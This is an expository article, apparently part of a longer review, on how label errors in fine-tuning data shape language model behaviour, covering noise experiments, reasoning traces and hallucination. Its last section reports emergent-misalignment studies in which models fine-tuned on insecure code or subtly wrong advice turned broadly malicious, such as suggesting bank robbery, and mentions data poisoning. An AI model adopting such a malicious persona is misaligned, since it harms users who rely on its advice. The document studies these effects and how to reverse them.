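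The correct answer can be the most common label without being the majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose that 20% of labels are correct and the rest are spread evenly over 80 different wrong answers. A model that fits these labels has a precision of 0.20 at temperature 1, 0.83 at temperature 0.5, and close to 1 near temperature 0. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a similar result in a later test with a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had 20% of the facts right. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but got close to 20% right at temperature 1.

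These simulated experts made their errors independently. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and the vote can then favor a misconception. Krestnikov compared random errors with a consistent false rule, using models with 86 million parameters. When the models always chose the most likely continuation, they solved 52.8% of problems after training on the random errors but only 35.5% after training on the false rule.

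A low temperature also doesn't give a model a reason to prefer one of two equally supported answers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four language models on invented biographies in which 1,000 people each had two conflicting entries for their university or employer. With random sampling off, each model gave the second version for roughly half of these people, so its answers looked certain even though the choice was in effect random.

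### When one annotator makes all the mistakes

Now suppose the 20 wrong labels have a common cause. One annotator handled all the informally worded messages and refused every one, perhaps because "hey can i get my money back" didn't look like a proper request. The other 80 messages are formal and have correct labels.

The flip rate is still 20%, but a message's tone now predicts its label perfectly. A model that ignores tone can't get its average loss below 0.50, whereas one that grants formal requests and refuses informal ones can get close to zero. Cross-entropy training therefore favours the model that has learned the annotator's habit. The table compares the two cases, assuming that a fifth of future customers also write informally.

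| | Random errors | One annotator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at temperature 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision near temperature 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Consistency: same message sampled twice | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Consistency: a formal and an informal wording | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Only rewording the message would reveal the second model's inconsistency. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the most likely answer to an informal message is the wrong one.

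*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) calls these errors feature-dependent and notes that most earlier research on text classification used only random errors. That research may therefore understate how hard label errors are to overcome.

Models learn to recognise annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-understanding datasets in which a few people had written most of the examples. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, with and without a code identifying who wrote each example. The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and by less than two percentage points on CommonsenseQA and MNLI. The model could often identify prolific annotators from the text alone. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.76 and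 0.91 for the top five annotators in CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for those in the much larger MNLI.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on annotators whose examples were missing from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. The test sets were small, and these annotators might have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific annotator's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so unfamiliar style accounted for much of the difficulty. Accuracy changed only marginally on MNLI, possibly because it has about 400,000 examples and depends less on a few annotators.

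The annotators in this study wrote the questions themselves, which gave the model more clues to their identity than if they had only labelled other people's messages. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested labelling habits directly in *Beyond Demographics* by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings that 2,614 annotators gave for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding the annotator's ID to the input made the model much better at predicting that person's ratings of new texts. Age, gender, race and education helped less, and mostly when the combination was unusual enough to identify one person. Neither kind of information helped the model predict ratings by annotators missing from the training data.

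Orlikowski and colleagues gave the model the annotator's identity, which a customer's message wouldn't contain. They showed that a model can learn personal labelling habits, and the earlier BERT results show that it can sometimes infer the annotator from the text. In the refund example, the model only has to detect the informal tone, which is much easier.

Krestnikov also varied how predictable the errors were. In one set of models, a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared in the training data. The correct answer's share of the probability fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with at least 54% when the errors were random. This drop could mean that the models had moved towards the false answers, or only that they were less sure of the right one. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer used in training.

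A record of who labelled what can help undo such errors. *REALM* (2026) treats each label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, and estimates each annotator's reliability during fine-tuning. This approach would probably work poorly on the refund labels, because the annotator wasn't guessing. Nobody else labelled an informal message, so the data also can't show whether the annotator or the tone explains the refusals. If five annotators had split the messages randomly, the one who refuses informal requests would have mislabelled only about four of the 20, and the most likely answer to an informal message would again be correct.

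### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the 100 requests as one input with 100 labels. In real training data most prompts occur only once, so the conflicting labels belong to similar but different prompts. A large model could then fit all 100 labels exactly, even if the errors were random, by memorising some detail of each mislabelled message. Its answer to the next customer would depend on what it learned before and while memorising those details.

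Networks often learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows this even for a simple linear model. Correctly labelled examples dominate the early updates, but they have little effect once the model fits them, and the wrong labels then dominate. In the refund example, a model that starts at 50% gets an equally strong push from every label, so the 80 correct ones outweigh the 20 wrong ones by four to one. At 80%, the pushes balance, and the model can reduce the loss further only by using details that distinguish one message from another.

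In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) observed the same sequence in small language models they trained to add four-digit numbers. They replaced 5% of the sums in the training data with wrong ones. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled problems. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong sums. By the end of training it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly. Its middle layers continued to compute correct sums for many of the memorised problems, but the last layer replaced those sums with the wrong labels.

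The wrong labels had almost no effect on new inputs, which is a better result than the calculation predicts. But addition has an exact rule, and the errors were few and random. Du and colleagues expect performance on new problems to collapse eventually as the share of wrong labels grows.

A network can also fit wrong labels before correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026) observed this, by a slight margin, in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, where they trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They used the entire dataset for each update, whereas developers normally train language models on small batches, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to language models. Still, developers can't assume that stopping training early will always avoid fitting the errors.

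Networks may memorise human errors more easily than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found this in image classification when it compared the two at the same error rate. A likely reason is that people mislabel images that look like something else, which gives the network a feature to associate with the mistake. Repeating the same label can also make a model worse on new data. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same randomly drawn vote for 50 passes through the data, the loss on new photographs was 0.669, compared with 0.503 when they drew a new vote for each pass.

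Long responses complicate the majority vote because temperature acts on each word the model picks, not on the decision to grant a refund. Suppose the 80 correct demonstrations open with ten different words, eight demonstrations for each, while all 20 refusals open with "Unfortunately". "Unfortunately" is then the most likely first word, at 20%, against 8% for each of the others. A model that always picked the most likely word would refuse every customer, even though 80% of its demonstrations grant the refund. At temperature 0.5, precision would fall from 0.80 to about 0.62. Real demonstrations are rarely this lopsided, but a standard template for refusals could produce a similar effect.

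Responses can also vary without being wrong, as when they word the same refund differently or give different answers to a subjective question. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators persistently disagree about matters such as politeness, developers should train on the full distribution of labels, not just the majority's choice. For those questions, a model that reproduces an 80 to 20 split is working as intended, and lowering the temperature would remove the minority's answer. The refund requests are different because the guideline gives them a single correct answer.

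## Experiments on fine-tuning with wrong responses

In theory, a model that always gives its most likely answer can still be correct despite random errors in its training data, as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Researchers test this by corrupting some of the responses in a training set, fine-tuning a model on the result and scoring it against correct answers. The drop in score ranges from almost nothing to enough to make the model useless. It depends largely on how much of each response is wrong and whether the errors have something in common.

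### Flipped labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers three models that are small or old by current standards: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B (500 million) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model to judge whether a review was positive or negative, to answer questions about a passage, and to translate English into French. Each training set had 10,000 examples, or 20,000 for translation. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the responses by reversing the labels on reviews, swapping in answers from other questions, or replacing translations with unrelated French sentences. The test sets contained only correct answers, and the models generated their responses without random sampling.

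| Task and measure | Model | No errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
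| | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

(F1 and BLEU measure how closely a response matches the reference answer or translation.)

With 40% of the review labels reversed, Qwen2 did little better than chance, even though most of the labels were still correct. One likely reason is that each review occurs only once, so the model has to infer the majority label from similar reviews, and a 60 to 40 majority is narrow. The model also trained on the data three times, so it could have memorised wrong labels.

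The errors may not have been random either. GPT-2's 75.5% comes from reversing the labels that most influenced the model. When the researchers reversed 40% of the labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%. If they chose the other models' errors the same way, the table overstates the harm from random errors.

Wrong answers that differ from each other should do less harm than reversed labels, which all support the same wrong answer. The translation results for the two larger models fit this idea, but the question-answering results do not, since Qwen2 lost 18 points. Perhaps this is because the substituted answers, taken from other questions, rarely appear in the passage, so they all train the model to answer with something outside it.

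The Llama-2 results are irregular. The model judged reviews slightly better with 30% of labels reversed than with none, and answered questions far better at 40% than at 30%. The researchers repeated the 40% review experiment with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and got accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The lowest is far worse than guessing, so that model had either learned the labels back to front or often failed to produce a valid label. The researchers suggest that 40% is close to a threshold at which small random differences in training determine the outcome. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how much damage that error rate does, and small differences between cells in the table may be due to chance.

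The damage was mostly in the layers that held information about the task. To find these layers, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's output for the review task and used a related method for the other two tasks. Early layers held little of this information and changed little when the labels were wrong, while later layers generally held more and changed more. In Qwen2's final layer, similarity to the model trained on correct labels (on a scale where 1 means the same structure) was 0.26 for reviews whose predicted label had changed and 0.61 for reviews whose predicted label had stayed the same. Testing accuracy alone would therefore miss some of the change. The wrong labels also took effect in the last layer of Du and colleagues' addition models.

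### Errors in instructions

The same study found that mistakes in the input barely reduced accuracy. The researchers added typing errors to about 10% of the words in some reviews, or grammatical errors to about 15%. Even when 40% of reviews contained these errors, Qwen2's accuracy stayed above 94%.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined three instruction datasets into about 123,000 examples. They damaged the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, but left the responses unchanged. After training with every instruction damaged, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 74.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the same as after training on clean instructions. Llama-3.1 8B scored 66.0%, compared with 65.8% after clean training, and its result on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 63.0% to 66.2%.

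Alajrami and colleagues also tested whether training on damaged instructions helps a model cope with garbled requests. The benefit on MMLU was tiny. When they damaged all the test instructions, Qwen scored 69.2% after this training and 68.9% after training on clean instructions.

Errors in instructions and errors in responses have different effects because developers commonly calculate the SFT loss only on the words of the response, as in the 2026 noise study. The model therefore does not learn to write misspelt instructions. It learns to give a good response to a slightly odd input, which may be useful, since users make typing errors too. Training on a wrong response to a clear instruction, however, makes the model more likely to give that response to the kind of input that users will send.

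In translation, the same flawed sentence can serve as either input or response, which allows a direct comparison. In *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, Zhu (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on pairs of English and German sentences in which software had produced the German by translating the English word by word. When the bad German was the response, the model began to translate literally, even from German to English, the opposite direction from its training. It translated a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying" as "The find I honestly said very annoying". When the bad German was the input, the harm was much smaller, and translation out of English sometimes improved.

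Fine-tuning on flawed Hausa harmed Llama-2 less than fine-tuning on flawed German. Zhu suggests that the model, which had been trained on very little Hausa, could not recognise the flaws well enough to imitate them. A model may therefore learn an annotator's bad habits faster in a subject in which it is already proficient.

An instruction can also be too incomplete to answer. Alpaca, a dataset written by a language model, contains a request to summarise an article about an animal rescue in Thailand. The article is missing, but the response still gives a summary, in which rescuers free 63 bears. This example trains the model to invent facts. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*, count such examples as errors because the model should ask for the missing text.

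### Real errors in published datasets

Weber-Genzel and colleagues found errors in all three of the widely used instruction datasets they checked. One Alpaca response correctly adds five numbers to get 34, then divides by 5 and gets 6.4 instead of 6.8. In another dataset, Super-Natural Instructions, a sentence about the S&P 500 and one about the Nasdaq are labeled as having the same meaning. A multiple-choice question with options A to D has the answer "1".

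The errors often affected most of a task's examples. The study compared versions of Super-Natural Instructions from before and after its final peer review, which changed responses in 455 tasks. For 17 of these tasks, three expert annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained errors.

To measure the effect, the team trained one model with 3 billion parameters on these 17 tasks plus 100 others, and a second on the same tasks with the errors corrected. About 8% of the first model's training examples were wrong. The two models scored 35.7 and 35.9 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference responses. The first model also gave correct answers to some inputs that were paired with wrong answers in its training data. This is good evidence that a few errors need not harm a model's general performance, but the scores come from tasks outside the training data, so they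 don't show how well either model did on the 17 flawed tasks.

One of the templates used to train the published model T0 asked whether two questions had the same meaning, but a fault had left every response to that template empty. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the template, T0 always returned an empty string, so its precision on these inputs was 0 and its consistency was 1. An error rate averaged over the whole dataset would not reveal this problem, because the errors affected every example for that template but only a small share of all the examples.

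Models also inherit errors when another model labels their training data. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) studies small models that mark names in text, such as those of people, organisations or diseases. It compares the F1 scores of a large model that did the task directly, a small model trained on the large model's labels, and a small model trained on correct labels.

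| Dataset | Small model, correct labels | Large model | Small model, large model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 74.2 | 71.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 73.4 | 70.3 |

On every dataset, the small model scored within about three points of its annotator and at least nine points below what it would have scored with correct labels. The errors were probably systematic, because training should have averaged out many of them if they had been random. In one set of labels for BC5CDR, a medical dataset, 63% of the errors were names that the large model had missed. Merdjanovska and colleagues then changed the loss to ignore suspected errors of particular types. This raised the average score on each dataset by only 0.8 to 2.0 points, a small part of the gap between wrong and correct labels.

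### Detecting and replacing wrong responses

An earlier method, RobustFT, tries to repair the labels before training. To evaluate it, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced errors into 30%, 50% or 70% of the training examples for five tests and fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B with and without repairs. The table gives scores for the three error rates in that order.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | RobustFT |
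|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.3 | 59.5, 47.5, 37.3 | 68.2, 68.0, 67.6 |
| ARC (science) | 82.7 | 70.7, 61.7, 47.5 | 84.9, 84.7, 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 66.4, 36.7, 32.8 | 75.8, 75.6, 75.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3, 78.6, 66.4 | 90.3, 88.5, 87.9 |
| FPB (finance) | 75.5 | 79.7, 58.4, 34.9 | 84.4, 80.5, 76.2 |

Luo and colleagues report that fine-tuning on data with 30% errors lowered the model's MMLU score by 8.9% in relative terms, or 5.8 percentage points. They compare the fine-tuned model with the original model, not with one fine-tuned on correct labels, so their table doesn't show how much of the fall came from the errors and how much from other effects of fine-tuning. On FPB, fine-tuning on data with 30% errors still improved the model's score.

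Bigger models were not reliably more robust to errors. At 30% errors on MMLU, Gemma 2 9B fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while Llama-3.2 3B stayed at about 55%.

RobustFT works in four steps:

1. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after repeated rounds of reasoning and self-criticism. If both answers agree with the label, the method treats the label as reliable.
2. For each remaining question, the model sees the most similar questions with reliable labels and answers again.
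3. A further prompt asks the model to weigh this answer against the earlier reasoned one and write a new label.
4. The method keeps the half of the new labels that came from the most confident answers, adds them to the reliable ones and fine-tunes the model on the result.

The first and last steps matter most. Without the check in the first step, the MMLU score at 30% errors was 65.3%, the same as before fine-tuning. Without the confidence filter, it was 65.7%.

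RobustFT recovered all the performance that ordinary SFT had lost, and usually a few points more, even when 70% of the labels were wrong. It could do this because the replacement labels came from the model's own knowledge, but relying on that knowledge is also its main weakness. If the model makes the same mistake as an annotator, both of its answers will match the wrong label, and the method will accept that label as reliable. If the annotator is right and the model is wrong, the method may replace or discard a label that would have been among the most useful for training.

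Artificial errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several ways to rank training examples by how suspicious they were. Their best method used the average probability that a model gave to each word of the response during training. On artificial errors it scored up to 84.3, compared with 50.0 for a random ranking. On real errors it scored at most 48.1 in one dataset, where a random ranking scored 34.9, and at most 55.4 in another, where a random ranking scored 45.1.

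### A few good examples or many mediocre ones

If wrong responses are hard to repair, a developer could instead collect fewer, better responses. The best-known argument for this comes from LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a 2023 paper that reported strong results from a small set of high-quality examples. LIMA argues that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what format to answer in.

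Zhu's translation experiments support this view. After training on only 32 good examples, Llama-2 7B translated at least as well as three general-purpose chat models of similar size. More data helped, but with diminishing returns, and 32 good examples produced a better translator than 1,024 of medium quality. The model probably knew how to translate already and only needed to learn what was wanted, so a poor set of examples could mislead it quickly. Zhu notes that just 32 flawed translations can do visible damage.

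In the newest comparison, by contrast, adding wrong responses improved accuracy. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained small models on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by another model. Adding 2,560 traces that reached a wrong answer to 512 that reached the correct one raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 20.4% to 26.4%. The gain was smaller when they started with more correct traces. Because the additions made the training set six times larger, the result shows that adding wrong traces can be better than adding none, but not that wrong traces are as good as correct ones.

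*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) also found that quantity helps with reasoning. Models trained on its set of 1.2 million reasoning examples did better than models trained on small, carefully chosen sets. Collecting up to 16 answers to the same question was an effective way to enlarge the data.

### Wrong answers in long reasoning

In several experiments that compared training sets of roughly equal size, wrong final answers did surprisingly little harm. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct reasoning traces, on the same number with wrong answers, and on correct traces they had damaged in various ways. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

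| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the content of each step. The digit results are also consistent with a majority vote. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. If all digits are replaced, every digit is equally likely, so the model would learn to write arbitrary numbers. This would explain why its accuracy collapsed.

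Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison of correct and wrong answers on a larger scale. They had a model attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, and sorted the results into 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Across several models, training only on the wrong traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on the correct ones. The difference on science, coding and general reasoning tests averaged about one percentage point.

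The models did not memorise the wrong answers. When Yu and colleagues tested them on their training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 34.6% after training on wrong traces and 36.4% after training on correct ones, up from about 13% before training. Training on problems that a model could already solve also improved its results on new problems. Both findings suggest that the models were learning how to work through problems rather than learning particular answers.

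Guha and colleagues tested whether checking answers is worth paying for as a developer. They tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, including verification by a language model and majority votes among answers, and compared training sets of 31,600 examples. None of the filters improved results significantly. But the answers came from a strong reasoning model and many were presumably already correct, so the filters had limited room to help.

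Filtering out wrong responses can do harm by removing difficult problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces with one trained on only the 421 of those traces that had correct answers. The first scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the second scored 43.3%. That gap is only two of the competition's 30 problems, and the training sets differed in size as well as correctness. The loss of difficult problems is still a plausible explanation, because the filter mostly removed long attempts at hard problems.

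These results seem to contradict the experiments with flipped labels, but the training examples differ in at least three ways. The first is the share of the response that is wrong. A review's label is the whole response, so flipping it makes everything the model learns from that example wrong. The traces in Yu and colleagues' main experiment averaged 1,337 words or word pieces, and hundreds of these may still be useful in a trace that ends in a wrong number.

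A model that learns to label an angry review positive will probably do the same with the next angry review. In geometry, a wrong answer to one problem doesn't carry over to other problems, but the habit of breaking a problem into steps can.

The third factor is whether the errors agree with each other. Arithmetic slips produce many different wrong numbers, but a two-way label has only one possible wrong answer. Reasoning errors that followed a rule would probably do more harm than scattered slips. Krestnikov's models, trained from scratch, learned a consistent false rule about as readily as the true one, and Zhu's literal translator picked up a systematic flaw in the same way.

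*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a strong model's reasoning traces can be better training material than solutions written by people, even when the traces end in wrong answers. It suggests that these traces are closer to how the trained model already writes. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a good training example either. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) examines traces that continue after reaching their conclusion and finds cases where cutting the extra text improves the trained model.

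A fine-tuned model can give a correct answer without sound reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. The models still answered 82% of similar problems correctly but never wrote a valid explanation. Their precision is 0.82 if the guideline covers only the final answer, but 0 if it also requires a valid explanation, as it might for a tutoring service.

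### Accuracy and consistency

None of these experiments calculated response consistency, and almost all measured only accuracy or a similar score. The 2026 noise study generated responses without random sampling, so its models should have repeated even their wrong answers when given the same input.

Luo and colleagues came closest to measuring consistency. They had GPT-4o reword the instructions, ran five tests, and reported the average accuracy and its spread. The spread grew only slightly as errors in the training data increased, but many answers can change even when the spread is small, as they did in Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase tests.

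Yu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to every test problem, which is enough to calculate consistency, but they report only the average accuracy. An average of 26% could mean that a model always solves the same quarter or so of the problems, or that it solves each problem about a quarter of the time. Two independent responses to the same problem would both be correct for 26% of problems in the first case and about 7% in the second. Fine-tuning on wrong traces could therefore make a model's answers less consistent while leaving its average accuracy almost unchanged.

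## What wrong labels teach about other questions

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to questions that its training data never mentions. Suppose a demonstration answers "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" with "It's not totally clear why she went to jail." Training could make this answer more probable by changing what the model states about Clinton, by making it go along with false premises in general, or by making it vaguer about everything. The label doesn't determine which of these changes will occur. Researchers have found such side effects after training on bad advice, on a model's own unchecked answers and even on correct answers.

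### Correct answers that the model doesn't know

An expert annotator may write a correct demonstration that contains facts the model never learned in pretraining. Several researchers had suspected that such demonstrations train a model to make things up, because it learns to state facts whether or not it knows them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

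The researchers first had to establish what the model knew. They asked it each factual question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. If none of these 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. By this standard the model didn't know 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

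The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model memorised them. A simple formula fitted the accuracy, in per cent, across all the datasets:

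accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, each as a share of the dataset. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. The effect was largest for a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

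Accuracy also fell on types of question missing from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge didn't support.

They also replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know" in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer reduced it. But the model now answered only 58.7% of questions. Out of all questions, it got about 36% right instead of 43%, and about 22% wrong instead of 57%. Most users would probably accept that trade-off for medical questions, though perhaps not for questions where a wrong answer does little harm.

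Later researchers confirmed the effect but disputed the cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in three small models from the Qwen and Llama families. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million invented facts, the city-like names had reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. The model knew none of the invented places beforehand, so if it had learned a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues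 instead attribute the drop to interference. A model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. In their mathematical account, the push is proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the overlap between the two names' internal representations.

Penalising the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself reduced the loss from 15 points to 2. The model still learned almost as many new facts.

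But the experiment with codes doesn't fully rule out a habit of guessing. A code looks nothing like a city, so a model might learn to guess about codes and still answer normally about cities. Kaplan and colleagues also measured accuracy only on facts the model had known, whereas a habit of guessing would show up most clearly on questions it can't answer.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on such questions in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the responses in a set of volunteer-written demonstrations into separate claims and quizzed Qwen3-4B-Base on each. The model could consistently recall 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge. They then built three versions of the dataset with the same prompts and 302 refusals each, but different shares of known claims in the other responses. The table shows the results of asking models trained on each version for biographies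 of 500 people.

| Known claims in training data | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 214 times and another 4 times. A likely reason is that the training set with only known claims follows a rule the model can learn, which is to answer when it has the relevant knowledge and refuse when it doesn't. Many answers in the other training sets break that rule. Interference between similar names doesn't easily explain this result, so both accounts may be partly right. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can damage a model's existing knowledge and also change when it attempts an answer.

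A factually correct label can therefore be bad for a particular model, though it might be harmless for a larger one that has already learned the facts. Removing unknown claims also has drawbacks. The most cautious model in the table gave the fewest correct claims, and a similar model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing. Developers also can't simply substitute the model's own answers for the annotators'. When Becker and colleagues tried this, 34.0% of the claims in the biographies were correct, compared with 36.0% after training on the original demonstrations.

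### Bad advice in a single field

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

OpenAI researchers extended the experiment to ordinary advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. They defined misalignment as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, for example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested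 robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The researchers then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Broad misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. For insecure code, a mild effect appeared only when 75% of the answers were incorrect. Wang and colleagues warn that these figures are not safe limits, because deliberate data poisoning in earlier research changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

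The researchers looked for changes inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. It had already risen when 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the models still showed no misbehaviour in tests. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced them.

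Strengthening this feature also lowered the original model's loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets, which is good evidence for how the effect arises. Acting like an unscrupulous character makes the model more likely to give bad car advice, so training on that advice strengthens the character, and the model then also answers questions about money in that character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

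A simplified calculation shows why the share of wrong answers matters. Suppose that training must choose between two characters: a careful adviser who is wrong 2% of the time and a bad one who is wrong 80% of the time. Each wrong answer in the data is 40 times as probable from the bad adviser (0.80/0.02), and each correct answer is 4.9 times as probable from the careful one (0.98/0.20). If s is the share of wrong answers, the two advisers fit the data equally well when

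s ln 40 = (1 − s) ln 4.9,

which gives s ≈ 0.30. With fewer wrong answers than that, the careful adviser fits better. The error rates are invented, so the threshold itself means little, but the calculation shows how correct examples can hold back a bad disposition until the errors become common enough.

Correct data can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of correct health answers reduced the rate to 0.5%, but even with longer retraining on health answers, the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to be enough, but largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. Once the researchers removed that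 difference, further training could make the models misaligned again. It is unclear whether length affected Wang and colleagues' result.

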